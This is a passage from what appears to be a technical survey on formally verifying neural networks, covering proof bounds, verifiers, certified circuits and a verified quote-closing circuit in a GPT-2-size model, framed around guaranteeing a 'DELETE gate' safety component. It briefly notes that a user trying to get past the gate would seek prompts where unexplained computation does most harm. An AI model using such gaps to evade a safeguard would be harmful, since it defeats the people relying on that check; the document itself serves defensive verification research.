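Only pessimal ablation gives a sound bound. Suppose the gate contributes 5 points, the explained part always contributes −1, and the unexplained part, u(x), ranges from −2 to 2 with an average of 0. Zero and mean ablation both give a margin of 4, which is too high for prompts where u(x) is negative. Pessimal ablation gives 2, the true worst case, if the prover can establish the exact range of u(x), but −26 if the prover can show only that u(x) is at least −30. The network is the same in both cases, so the 28-point difference comes entirely from what the prover knows about u(x).

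A prover usually considers some cases that no input can produce. Gross and colleagues call these relaxed inputs. Each real input needs at least one relaxed counterpart on which the model does no better, so a guarantee for all relaxed inputs also covers the real ones. In the shortcut for the direct path, a relaxed input has a different last number for each candidate answer. No real sequence looks like that, but the relaxed version takes far less work to check.

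Pessimal ablation can therefore assign a large penalty to a part that seems to do nothing. Gross told Filan that replacing the model's table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern seems, if anything, to improve performance. The rest of the table is irrelevant by the usual experimental standard, but it isn't exactly zero, so a prover has to show that it is harmless on every input.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

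Gross and colleagues measure the amount of understanding in a proof by its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. Each part the proof treats as a black box counts as a table to fill in by computation. A box that takes one of 64 numbers and returns two real numbers has 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions. The unexplained dimensionality is the sum of the dimensions of all the boxes.

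For four-number inputs, the brute-force proof treats the whole model as one box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 output scores, for a total of 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof uses the model's division into separate paths, so it needs only three 64-by-64 tables and two small tables for the effects of position, or 12,800 entries in all. The next table gives the dimensions and operation counts, rounded to powers of two.

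| Proof | Dimensions, four numbers | Operations | Dimensions, twenty numbers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ | 2¹²⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁹ |
| Subcubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 2²⁴ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2¹² | 2²² | 2¹² | 2²⁴ |

Proofs that leave more of the computation unexplained are longer, and the difference grows with the size of the domain. Each extra number in the input makes the single large box 64 times larger but hardly changes the tables of the cubic proof. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single box for all four-token prompts would have 10²⁵ dimensions.

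Gross and colleagues call the correlation only suggestive, and the table supports their caution. The low-rank proof has half as many unexplained dimensions as the subcubic proof but is no shorter. The measure also doesn't reflect how tight a bound is. Leaving out the mean+diff trick halves the subcubic bound for four numbers without changing the number of unexplained dimensions.

### One error term, from 1.85 to 97

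The drawback of avoiding computation is clearest in one small part of the largest-number model. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After the low-rank approximation removes the strongest patterns, the remainder of each matrix looks like random noise. The proof needs a bound on how much the product of these remainders can change the difference between the attention scores of two numbers.

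In the copy that they examined most closely, the exact answer is 1.85. The scale here is that of the scores before the model divides them by √32. On this scale, a number's score rises by about 7 for each step up, so the noise is worth about a quarter of a step and is nearly harmless. Finding that out takes a full multiplication of the matrices, and the cost of this grows with the square of the vocabulary size. Cheaper methods give looser bounds:

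| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 |
| Multiply out part of the product, then apply the max row-diff trick once | 5.67 |
| Multiply the four matrices' greatest stretching factors | 43 |
| Apply the max row-diff trick factor by factor | 97.06 |
| Multiply the four matrices' overall sizes (root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

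The methods that take little compute ignore cancellation among the many positive and negative terms that sum to each entry of a matrix product. A sum of 32 terms that are each +1 or −1 at random typically has a magnitude of about 6, but a prover who doesn't know the signs has to allow for 32. Three multiplications in a row can introduce this overestimate three times.

A bound of 97 is as large as the score difference between two numbers 14 steps apart. With this bound, a prover can guarantee that the largest number gets the most attention only if it exceeds every smaller number by at least 15. Only about 37 percent of inputs meet this condition. When Gross and colleagues replaced the bound of 5.67 with 97.06 and changed nothing else, the accuracy they could prove for this copy fell from 0.635 to 0.293.

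For a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors 1,000 numbers wide, the full product would take on the order of 2.5 trillion operations, the partial product 50 billion and the factor-by-factor method 50 million. Even the largest of these is feasible, and Gross agreed with Filan that multiplying out matrices is not the main obstacle in a big network. The difficulty comes from nonlinear steps between the matrices. The prover then has to consider every way those steps could interact, which can amount to running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues speculate that, in many cases, there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

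### How errors grow from layer to layer

In a deep network, later layers process the errors of earlier ones. Manning-Coe and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, set out the standard way to bound the result. Let aₗ be the true residual stream after layer l and âₗ the stream according to the explanation. Call the layer's function fₗ. Its Lipschitz constant Kₗ is a number such that two inputs at distance d always lead to outputs at most Kₗ × d apart. The triangle inequality then gives

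‖aₗ − âₗ‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(âₗ₋₁)‖ + ‖fₗ(âₗ₋₁) − âₗ‖ ≤ Kₗ × (error after layer l − 1) + δₗ

The first term is the old error after it has passed through the layer. The second, δₗ, is the new error that arises because the explanation of this layer is imperfect. If the explanation starts out exact, three layers give

total error ≤ δ₃ + K₃δ₂ + K₃K₂δ₁

The total error is at most the sum, over all layers, of each layer's own error times the product of the Lipschitz constants of all later layers.

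If 12 layers each have an error of 0.01 and every constant is 1, the total error is at most 0.12. The bound rises to 0.21 with constants of 1.1, to 2.57 with constants of 1.5, and to 0.01 × (2¹² − 1) = 40.95 with constants of 2. The first layer accounts for half of that last figure, because its error may double eleven times.

A constant of 2 is realistic for a transformer layer. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so any error already in the stream passes through at full size. If the output can also change by as much as the input does, the prover has to use a constant of 2 unless they can show that the two effects partly cancel.

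Attention makes these constants hard to bound because it multiplies parts of its input by one another. Consider a simplified head that attends to two earlier positions, where the current position holds x and the earlier ones hold 0 and y. The attention scores are 0 and xy, and the head outputs the weighted average y / (1 + e^(−xy)). Near x = 0, this output changes y²/4 times as fast as x. That factor is 1 for y = 2 and 100 for y = 20, and it grows without limit, so no constant works for all inputs. The prover therefore has to bound the size of the vectors first. Most transformers limit it by rescaling each vector before the attention step, but rescaling a short vector also magnifies any error in it.

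Automatic verifiers handle these products by enclosing them in simpler convex regions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports that these regions are often loose enough to cause frequent false alarms, which are warnings of violations that do not exist.

In the file-system example, suppose a gate provably adds exactly 5 points to the margin, and in tests the rest of the model never subtracts more than 1. Every tested prompt then has a margin of at least 4. But if the best provable limit on what the rest can subtract is 97, the guaranteed margin is −92, which is too low to prove the property even though the gate's contribution is known exactly. These numbers are illustrative. The 97 comes from attention scores in a toy model, which are a different quantity from output margins.

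Raising the gate's contribution to 98 may not solve this, because if later layers read what the gate writes, a stronger signal may also change their output more. Suppose the prover can only bound that change at κ points for each point the gate adds. If the gate adds s points, the guaranteed margin is s − κs − 97. When κ is 1 or more, no gate strength makes this margin positive.

### A proof built from learned features

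People worked out the explanations behind the earlier proofs by hand, which is impractical for a language model. Manning-Coe and colleagues studied how to derive a proof from features found by training. They used a crosscoder, a small auxiliary network that describes the residual stream at many layers with one shared list of features. Each feature has a strength on each token and a direction for each layer. The sum of a layer's directions, weighted by the strengths, should reproduce the stream at that layer. Their main model has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the model's four layers.

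The proof starts by recording the feature strengths for every token in the dataset. It then uses the last layer's directions to compute a predicted output and its loss without running the model. Finally, it bounds the distance between this prediction and the real output, using the inequality from the previous subsection. The error δₗ now measures how badly the features describe what layer l does.

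A prover can save work by sending each feature through a layer once instead of once for every token, but this is valid only if features do not interact. In an MLP they do, because the neurons are nonlinear. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Separately, the ReLU outputs are 3 and 0, which sum to 3, but together the features produce ReLU(1) = 1. Manning-Coe and colleagues keep the largest contributor at each neuron, which they call the dominant feature, and count all others as error. Gross told Filan while the project was under way that checking features in pairs takes roughly as many runs as the square of the number of features.

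In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for only 30 percent of the total contribution at a neuron on average, so most of the input ends up in the error term. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained crosscoders with a penalty on the non-dominant contributions. The dominant share rose to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80 percent with a 20 percent increase. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone retained 63 percent of what the full reconstruction achieved in the second layer, compared with 10 percent without the penalty.

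The penalty mostly moves the error into the reconstruction. At the setting that reaches 80 percent, the full reconstruction in the second layer retains only half as much performance as the unpenalised one. On a model trained for modular addition, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60 percent. Each neuron in that model combines a sine and a cosine, and the computation depends on information from both. The interaction between features is therefore part of the computation, so a prover cannot treat it as a small correction.

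Manning-Coe and colleagues get non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer, but their bound for the whole model is vacuous. They have only partly analysed attention, where the pattern depends on position, values from several positions mix, and each query and key combines many features. They have not yet analysed the rescaling steps in detail. On one example text, they found that only a few pairs of features strongly affected attention, which may eventually allow a shorter proof.

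Even a tight version of the theorem would not prove that the gate meets its specification. The theorem is about the average loss on a dataset, and it needs a list of feature strengths for each text. It does not cover prompts outside the dataset.

### How much current feature dictionaries leave out

The same study gives one measure of the unexplained computation. It replaced the activity in one layer's MLP with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how much of that layer's contribution to prediction survived. On average, more than 90 percent survived in the first layer but only 13 percent in the last.

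In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia-1.4B. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are feature dictionaries for single layers, with 65,536 features at each of four layers. The standard version captured between 82 and 90 percent of the variance in the residual stream, depending on how many features could be active at once. Because variance is a squared length, the remaining 10 to 18 percent corresponds to a typical error vector 31 to 42 percent as long as the part of the stream that varies. An error of that size in each layer is far above the 0.01 in the worked example, and a proof would have to use the worst error rather than the typical one.

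Captured variance is also a poor guide to what matters for the output. Poduval and colleagues trained a second kind of dictionary only on the part of each layer that a linear function of the previous selected layer could not predict. It captured less variance, 78 to 86 percent, yet preserved the model's predictions better in many of the tests. In the best case, with all four layers replaced, the model's loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 13 percent. Each dictionary in that test received the stream from an unmodified run, and the results were worse when errors from earlier replacements could affect later ones.

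All these figures measure how well features reproduce the stream at certain points. Between those points, the original attention heads and MLPs still compute each layer's output. Even if a dictionary reproduced the stream perfectly, a prover would still have to explain how each layer turns one set of features into the next.

### Whether the noise is harmless in practice

Worst-case bounds may far exceed the errors that ordinarily occur. If the 12 errors of 0.01 point in random directions and no layer magnifies them, their sum is typically about 0.035, less than a third of the worst case. Poduval and colleagues similarly found that in Pythia-1.4B, with standard dictionaries, replacing all four layers at once did less damage than the four separate replacements added together. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

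Gross and colleagues also tested whether the leftover matrices in the largest-number model behave like noise. They replaced the entries with random numbers from the same distribution, multiplied the matrices and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference in attention scores averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual matrices gave 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so they contain some structure that makes the error worse. Gross and colleagues suspect that this structure comes from the training data. Errors are greatest for large numbers, where the second-largest number tends to be further below the largest and a little noise matters less.

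The random estimate of 1.31 is much closer to the truth than the bound of 97, and is probably a better guide to how the model usually behaves. But it is 29 percent too low, so it is not a sound bound. When researchers replaced supposed noise in modular-addition models with random values, the results deteriorated in much the same way as the proved bounds did. This finding is early and very tentative, but it suggests that much of the supposed noise may be computation that nobody has identified. A user trying to get past the gate would look for prompts on which such computation does the most harm.

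### What complexity theory rules out

Better mathematics could tighten many of these bounds, but complexity theory suggests that some claims will remain hard to prove with any technique. Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. An input that violates the property is a short proof of the violation, but finding one may take very long. Each neuron is either on or off, so the number of combinations can double with every neuron, and the 512 neurons in the modular-addition model allow up to 2⁵¹² combinations.

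The claim that no input violates the property has no such obvious witness. Deciding whether it is true is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of complements of NP problems. If every true claim of this kind had an efficiently checkable proof whose length grew no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ. If they do, some true safety claims about ReLU networks have no proof that short in any system whose proofs a computer can check efficiently.

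This result is about the hardest cases in an infinite family of networks, so it doesn't imply that any particular gate lacks a short proof. Regular structure can provide one, as the symmetry of the permutation networks shows.

For transformers, the answer depends on input length and arithmetic precision. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer produce a chosen verdict. For the gate, the verdict would be that the code is missing and DELETE still ranks first. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines the same question for a simplified transformer in which each head attends to exactly one position.

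| Setting | Difficulty of finding out whether such a text exists | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, unlimited precision | Undecidable: no program answers correctly in every case | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Length limit, with problem size measured by the limit itself | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Length limit, with problem size measured by the digits of the limit | NEXPTIME-complete: can take exponential time even to check a witness | Sälzer and colleagues |
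| Any length, fixed number of bits per value | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Any length, fixed precision, one position per head | EXPSPACE-complete: can need exponential memory | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

The two results with a length limit describe the same task. A limit of one million tokens takes only seven digits to write down, but the shortest violating prompt might fill the whole million. Such a prompt is enormous compared with the seven digits, but short compared with the text that the model can process. The NP-complete case is the closest to practice because deployed models have a fixed context window. Any violation of the gate's rule can then be shown with a prompt that fits in the window, but a true rule may have no short proof.

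If inputs can be any length, even the shortest input that violates a property may be extremely long. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer of moderate size can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the size of the network. For N = 10, this number has 309 digits. Such a transformer could behave well on every text that anyone will ever write and still violate its specification on a longer one. The researchers argue that checking is hard because transformers can describe some rules exponentially more compactly than recurrent networks can, so a checker has to unpack a great deal of structure. They also prove that it is equally hard to decide whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts, which is the exact form of the bridging problem between a model and its simplified stand-in.

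The hard cases in these proofs are transformers whose weights were chosen to make them simulate a computer or solve a puzzle, so trained models may be easier to verify. The theorems also don't rule out verifiers that sometimes end without an answer, as all practical verifiers for transformers do.

### Designers, auditors and AI theorem provers

Finding a proof is separate work from checking it. Compact proofs are quick to check, and Gross told Filan that their length does not include the time spent studying a network or training a crosscoder. If a designer supplies a proof with a circuit, the user only has to check it. An auditor who receives only the weights has to reconstruct the explanation and find a proof, without knowing whether a short one exists.

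The designer can also change the network until a proof becomes possible. Gross described using further training to suppress noise that serves no purpose, and controlling how much circuits overlap when the noise is a side effect of useful work elsewhere. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so they interfere little. But checking this for 100,000 directions takes about five billion pairwise comparisons, and Gross said that a faster general check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. A designer who picks the directions by a systematic rule can bound all the overlaps at once.

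For the DELETE gate, this advantage covers c(x) but not r(x), unless the engineer is willing to retrain the original model as well.

AI systems that search for proofs narrow the gap between designer and auditor by reducing the work of searching. They can probably find much better inequalities, since 1.85 and 97 are so far apart. Users do not have to trust the AI system, because a separate program can check its proof. Gross also sees proofs as a good target for AI systems that explain networks, because a proof's length and tightness are harder to game than a verbal description of a neuron.

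The length of the shortest proof depends on the network, the claim and the rules of the proof system, so no prover, human or AI, can reduce it. If a powerful AI prover searches for a long time and finds nothing, the claim may be false, it may have no short proof, or the search may have missed one. An auditor can go no further at that point, but a designer can simplify the network or restrict the declared domain and try again.

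## Automatic verifiers applied to circuits in small networks

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to compute whether the property holds throughout the region. Unlike the proofs described so far, each of which people designed around the workings of one kind of model, this method doesn't require understanding how the network works. Researchers developed verifiers largely to show that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification, and some have now applied them to circuits.

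### How a verifier reaches an answer

A typical run starts with an attack, which follows the network's gradients towards inputs that might violate the property. If the attack finds nothing, the verifier computes bounds layer by layer. Consider a network with two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the specification is that y stays below 0.6. The property holds because the maximum of y is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately, without using the relation between them. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property.

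Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. The first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2. For the second, the verifier can use the fact that ReLU(z) is at least αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75

No other slope gives a lower maximum, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. Below 0, both neurons are off and y is 0. Above 0, the first neuron equals x exactly, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases satisfy the specification, so it holds for the whole region.

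Bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines it with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor, and tunes the slopes of those bounds by gradient ascent. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it took first place in the field's annual contest. Enough splits would settle any question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each neuron, so verifiers run with a time limit and return "unknown" when they reach it.

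The contest awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, and the organisers accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One of the 13 entries, SobolBox, sometimes uses sampled bounds to report that a property holds, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". An AI coding agent wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months. An engineer who relies on a "holds" verdict therefore needs either a certificate that a separate program can check or good reason to trust the verifier's code.

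### Why transformers are harder

Once a split fixes a ReLU neuron as on or off, the neuron is linear and the verifier can treat it exactly. Attention scores contain products qk of two varying quantities, which remain nonlinear however often the verifier splits their ranges, so splitting does not allow the same exact treatment.

Verifiers bound each product qk between planes. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, one valid upper bound is q − k + 1. It is exact at q = −1 and k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. Another valid upper bound, −q + k + 1, is exact at the second corner and 4 too high at the first. Taking the smaller of the two everywhere would be tighter, but the result is not a plane, and carrying both planes through every product makes the computation grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead blend the two planes and tune the blend separately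 for each product. On six-layer transformers, their method certified regions up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by an earlier method that always used the same plane.

Softmax is also nonlinear, and a verifier loses accuracy if it ignores that attention shares sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose shares lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the third token has at least 0.2, so if the first has 0.5, the second has at most 0.3. The first token therefore always leads by at least 0.2.

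Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its spread, which also depends on the input. Liu and colleagues left this division out of most of their models. Zhang and colleagues keep it and rely on the fact that, before the learned scaling, no entry of a normalised vector with d entries can exceed √(d − 1). For GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, this limit is about 28. The limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely, but a typical entry is only about 1.

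### How large a transformer verifiers can handle

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that little work has been done so far on verifying transformers. The vision transformers in the 2026 contest have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas the largest image network without attention has 138 million. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of how hard a network is to verify, however. Some image generators in the contest have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, so the verifier has a much smaller region to search.

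Liu and colleagues certified text classifiers with up to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each of their 1,400 tasks concerns the sentiment of a sentence in which only one word's vector may vary.

Zhang and colleagues worked with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and, in one test, a 355-million-parameter version. They mostly checked whether an attention head still attends most to the same token when every number in the token vectors shifts slightly. In the first layer of the smaller model, they certified this in 70.2 percent of cases. Attacks found no violation in 72.7 percent, so even a perfect method could have certified only slightly more. In the second layer, they certified 47.9 percent of cases, and attacks found no violation in 78.1 percent. They also certified the model's next-token prediction over the full vocabulary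 for 20 of 50 texts.

The results beyond the first layer are not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues have a sound bound for the error that builds up between layers but in practice use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2. They attacked 450 certified cases and found no counterexample. The regions are also too small to contain a second prompt, since the shifts are typically 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. For the DELETE gate, such a certificate would cover a single text, which the engineer could check by running the model once.

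Verification over small regions can still show differences between heads in a circuit. Earlier researchers had put two first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small in the same class because both attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name, and certified one head's behaviour on all 60 but the other's on only one. Loose bounds can also make certification fail, but they probably don't explain this difference, because the bounds in this layer were nearly tight.

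Somani reached GPT-2 scale by a different route, with a circuit designed so that a solver could check it.

### Certifying a circuit against its parent network

A verifier normally examines one network, but a proof that a circuit is faithful to its parent network involves two. Hadad and colleagues copy the circuit, place the copy beside the full network and feed both the same input. The verifier treats the pair as one larger network and checks whether the difference between their outputs can exceed a tolerance δ. The circuit is input-robust if

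|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region Z,

with the deleted parts fixed at some constant, here zero.

Hadad and colleagues built this check into a simple search that starts with the full network and tries to delete one part at a time, from the last layers to the first. In the usual version, a deletion stands if the outputs still agree on three sample images from one class. In the certified version, it stands only if the verifier proves agreement for every input in small regions around those images. They then used the verifier to test the circuits from both searches on the same regions.

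| Network | Parts | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuit: faithful throughout the region | Certified circuit: average size | Certified search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
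| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling search took less than a second for every network. Its circuits matched the network on the sample images, but more than half of them failed to match it on some nearby input. The certified circuits were faithful in 100 percent of cases because their search rejects every deletion that the verifier cannot certify. They had between one and three more parts on average, and finding them took minutes. These percentages omit the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the final check of the sampled circuit ran out of time.

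Certified circuits grow quickly as the region gets larger, until they contain nearly the whole network and, though still faithful, no longer isolate any part of it. For the digit network, the region in the table allows each input value to change by 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits remained faithful, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On the taxiing network, doubling the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.01 left certified circuits with almost all eight filters.

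Most of these certificates also cover only the score of the correct class. Bounding the margin between two tokens requires bounding both scores. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten scores of the digit network to stay within 4 points, the certified circuits kept 28.1 neurons on average, even with the smaller region.

### Letting the deleted parts vary

Input robustness describes a circuit whose surroundings are switched off, whereas a safety component has to work while the rest of the model is running and responding to the prompt. Patching robustness comes closer to this situation. It requires that the circuit stay faithful whatever values the deleted parts take, provided that the network can reach those values on some input in the region:

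|circuit(x, with the deleted parts as they are on input z) − network(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here x is a fixed, chosen image. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues run the full network on z and copy the activity of the deleted parts into the circuit, which runs on x. The verifier then searches over all z. This is a form of pessimal ablation that considers only values the network can produce together, so it does not penalise the circuit for impossible combinations.

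Circuits found with zero ablation passed this test in 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the network, and circuits found with mean ablation passed in 33 to 63 percent. Certified circuits passed every time, after searches of 176 to 5,409 seconds. The digit network's certified circuits were smaller than those from zero ablation, with 17 neurons instead of 20, probably because activity from a nearby image disturbs the output less than zeros do. On the photograph network, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, which left few parts to vary. The pass rates exclude the 31 percent of that network's zero- and mean-ablation circuits for which the verifier was inconclusive.

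Even patching robustness is not quite the right property for the DELETE gate. Its definition holds x fixed, but a new prompt changes both the gate's input and the rest of the model. Hadad and colleagues can vary both at once by stacking three networks, as they did for the digit network. A more basic problem is that faithfulness means agreement with the full model, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful to a model that breaks the rule. The engineer would have to replace the condition on δ with the specification itself, so that the verifier checks whether DELETE always scores below the best permitted token, whatever the other parts of the model do.

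The networks are also much smaller than a language model. All four process images, none has attention, and the largest has 72 parts that the search can remove. Each circuit is guaranteed only for the neighbourhoods of three images, or of one in some tests. Another three images may yield a different circuit, and no certificate covers inputs between the neighbourhoods.

### What one-at-a-time removal misses

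Researchers generally prefer the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, and they often look for it by removing parts one at a time. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show how this can go wrong. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six parts. It equals x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅.

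Now take the circuit consisting of v₁, v₂ and v₃, which also computes x₂. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so all of them appear necessary. But v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, and removing both leaves a correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest:

| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
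| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

v₁ alone computes the right answer, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, though the two circuits share no parts. The pair v₂ and v₄ therefore provides a bypass around v₁, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

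One-at-a-time removal gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the verifier checks input and patching robustness together, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of reachable part values is also reachable. The last assumption is strong for a real network, where the parts respond to the same input.

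Under monotonicity, one can also search for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts that a faithful circuit cannot leave out entirely. The smallest faithful circuit is then the smallest group that includes at least one part from every blocking set. In tests on the digit network, a search for blocking sets of up to three parts gave a lower limit on circuit size, and some circuits found by removing parts one at a time were exactly that size.

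Blocking sets can make a claim about bypasses precise. If the parts of an engineered circuit form a blocking set, no combination of the remaining parts can reproduce the model's behaviour throughout the region. This would not rule out a route that reproduces only the forbidden output.

### Certificates for the discovery procedure

The word "certified" can also refer to how researchers found a circuit. Discovery methods start from a set of examples, and replacing a few can change the resulting circuit. To address this, the procedure in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part only if the method selects it consistently enough across the runs.

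For image networks, the default deletion probability is 60 percent and the required consistency is 95 percent. Under these settings, each certified decision to include or exclude a part stays the same, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces one example. Other settings allow up to 59 such edits when the set of examples is large enough. The procedure does not need to bound the network's computation, so it works on standard models, including GPT-2 Small.

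That advantage comes from proving a different kind of theorem, one about which parts the procedure selects. The theorem would hold even for a discovery method that ignored its data and always returned the same ten neurons. It places no limit on what the circuit or the whole model does with an input outside the set of examples.

On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94 percent accuracy, compared with 7 percent for the full network. Anani and colleagues take such results as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. However, they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles. Whatever the reason for the high score, the circuit alone clearly does not behave like the full network, which is what a user would run. Anani and colleagues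 also warn against reading their certificates as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

A certificate that circuit discovery is stable may help an auditor who has to find a circuit in unfamiliar weights, but it doesn't help the designer of the DELETE gate, who already knows which parts belong to the gate.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) test an explanation of what the parts of a small transformer compute. They trained the model to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes every clause true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the early layers identify the clauses and the later layers evaluate the possible assignments.

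Palumbo and colleagues set four conditions for a valid explanation, which come from applying two requirements both to each step separately and to the whole chain of steps from the input onwards. The explanation's intermediate results must match the model's, and the model's answer must stay the same when steps of the explanation replace the corresponding layers. Each condition must hold with high probability for a randomly drawn formula. Palumbo and colleagues estimate that probability from test formulas, so the result is statistical evidence for an average claim. Checking the chain separately matters because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5 percent of formulas, every formula could hit an error at some step, and the single-step checks alone could not rule this out.

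## A circuit built so that it could be checked, at GPT-2 scale

Verifiers cannot yet handle an ordinary trained transformer, so Somani altered a model the size of GPT-2 Small until one of its circuits was simple enough to check. The first version of *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (May 2026) reported proofs only for a toy model and called direct verification at GPT-2 scale intractable. The second version (July 2026) reports a verified circuit in a model of that size. This result is probably the closest anyone has come to proving an engineered circuit correct inside a language model.

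The circuit closes quotation marks. If a prompt contains an unmatched single or double quotation mark, the next token should be the matching one. Somani also worked on a related task, in which the model closes a square or curly bracket.

### Four properties

Somani defines a circuit by a set E of connections, called edges, and runs it with every other contribution set to zero. The output is "projected", meaning that only the scores of a few candidate tokens count, here the two closing marks. Let d(E, x) be the candidate that the circuit scores higher on prompt x. Let P(x) be the output of a reference program, a short piece of ordinary code that finds the open quotation mark and returns the matching closing mark. D is the declared domain.

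| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference program | d(E, x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance to irrelevant content | d(E, x) = d(E, x′) for all x and x′ in D that differ only in ways declared irrelevant |
| Necessity of each edge | For every edge e in E, some x in D has d(E, x) ≠ d(E without e, x) |
| Robustness | For every x in D, adding any vector η with entries between −ε and ε to the final residual-stream vector leaves the decision unchanged |

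The four properties differ a good deal in strength. Invariance follows from agreement whenever the reference program ignores the irrelevant content, so checking it separately adds little here, though it would be useful for a task without a reference program. Showing that an edge is necessary takes only one prompt and applies only to the isolated circuit. The full model may not need that edge, because it has other routes available. Robustness is the only one of the four that covers infinitely many cases.

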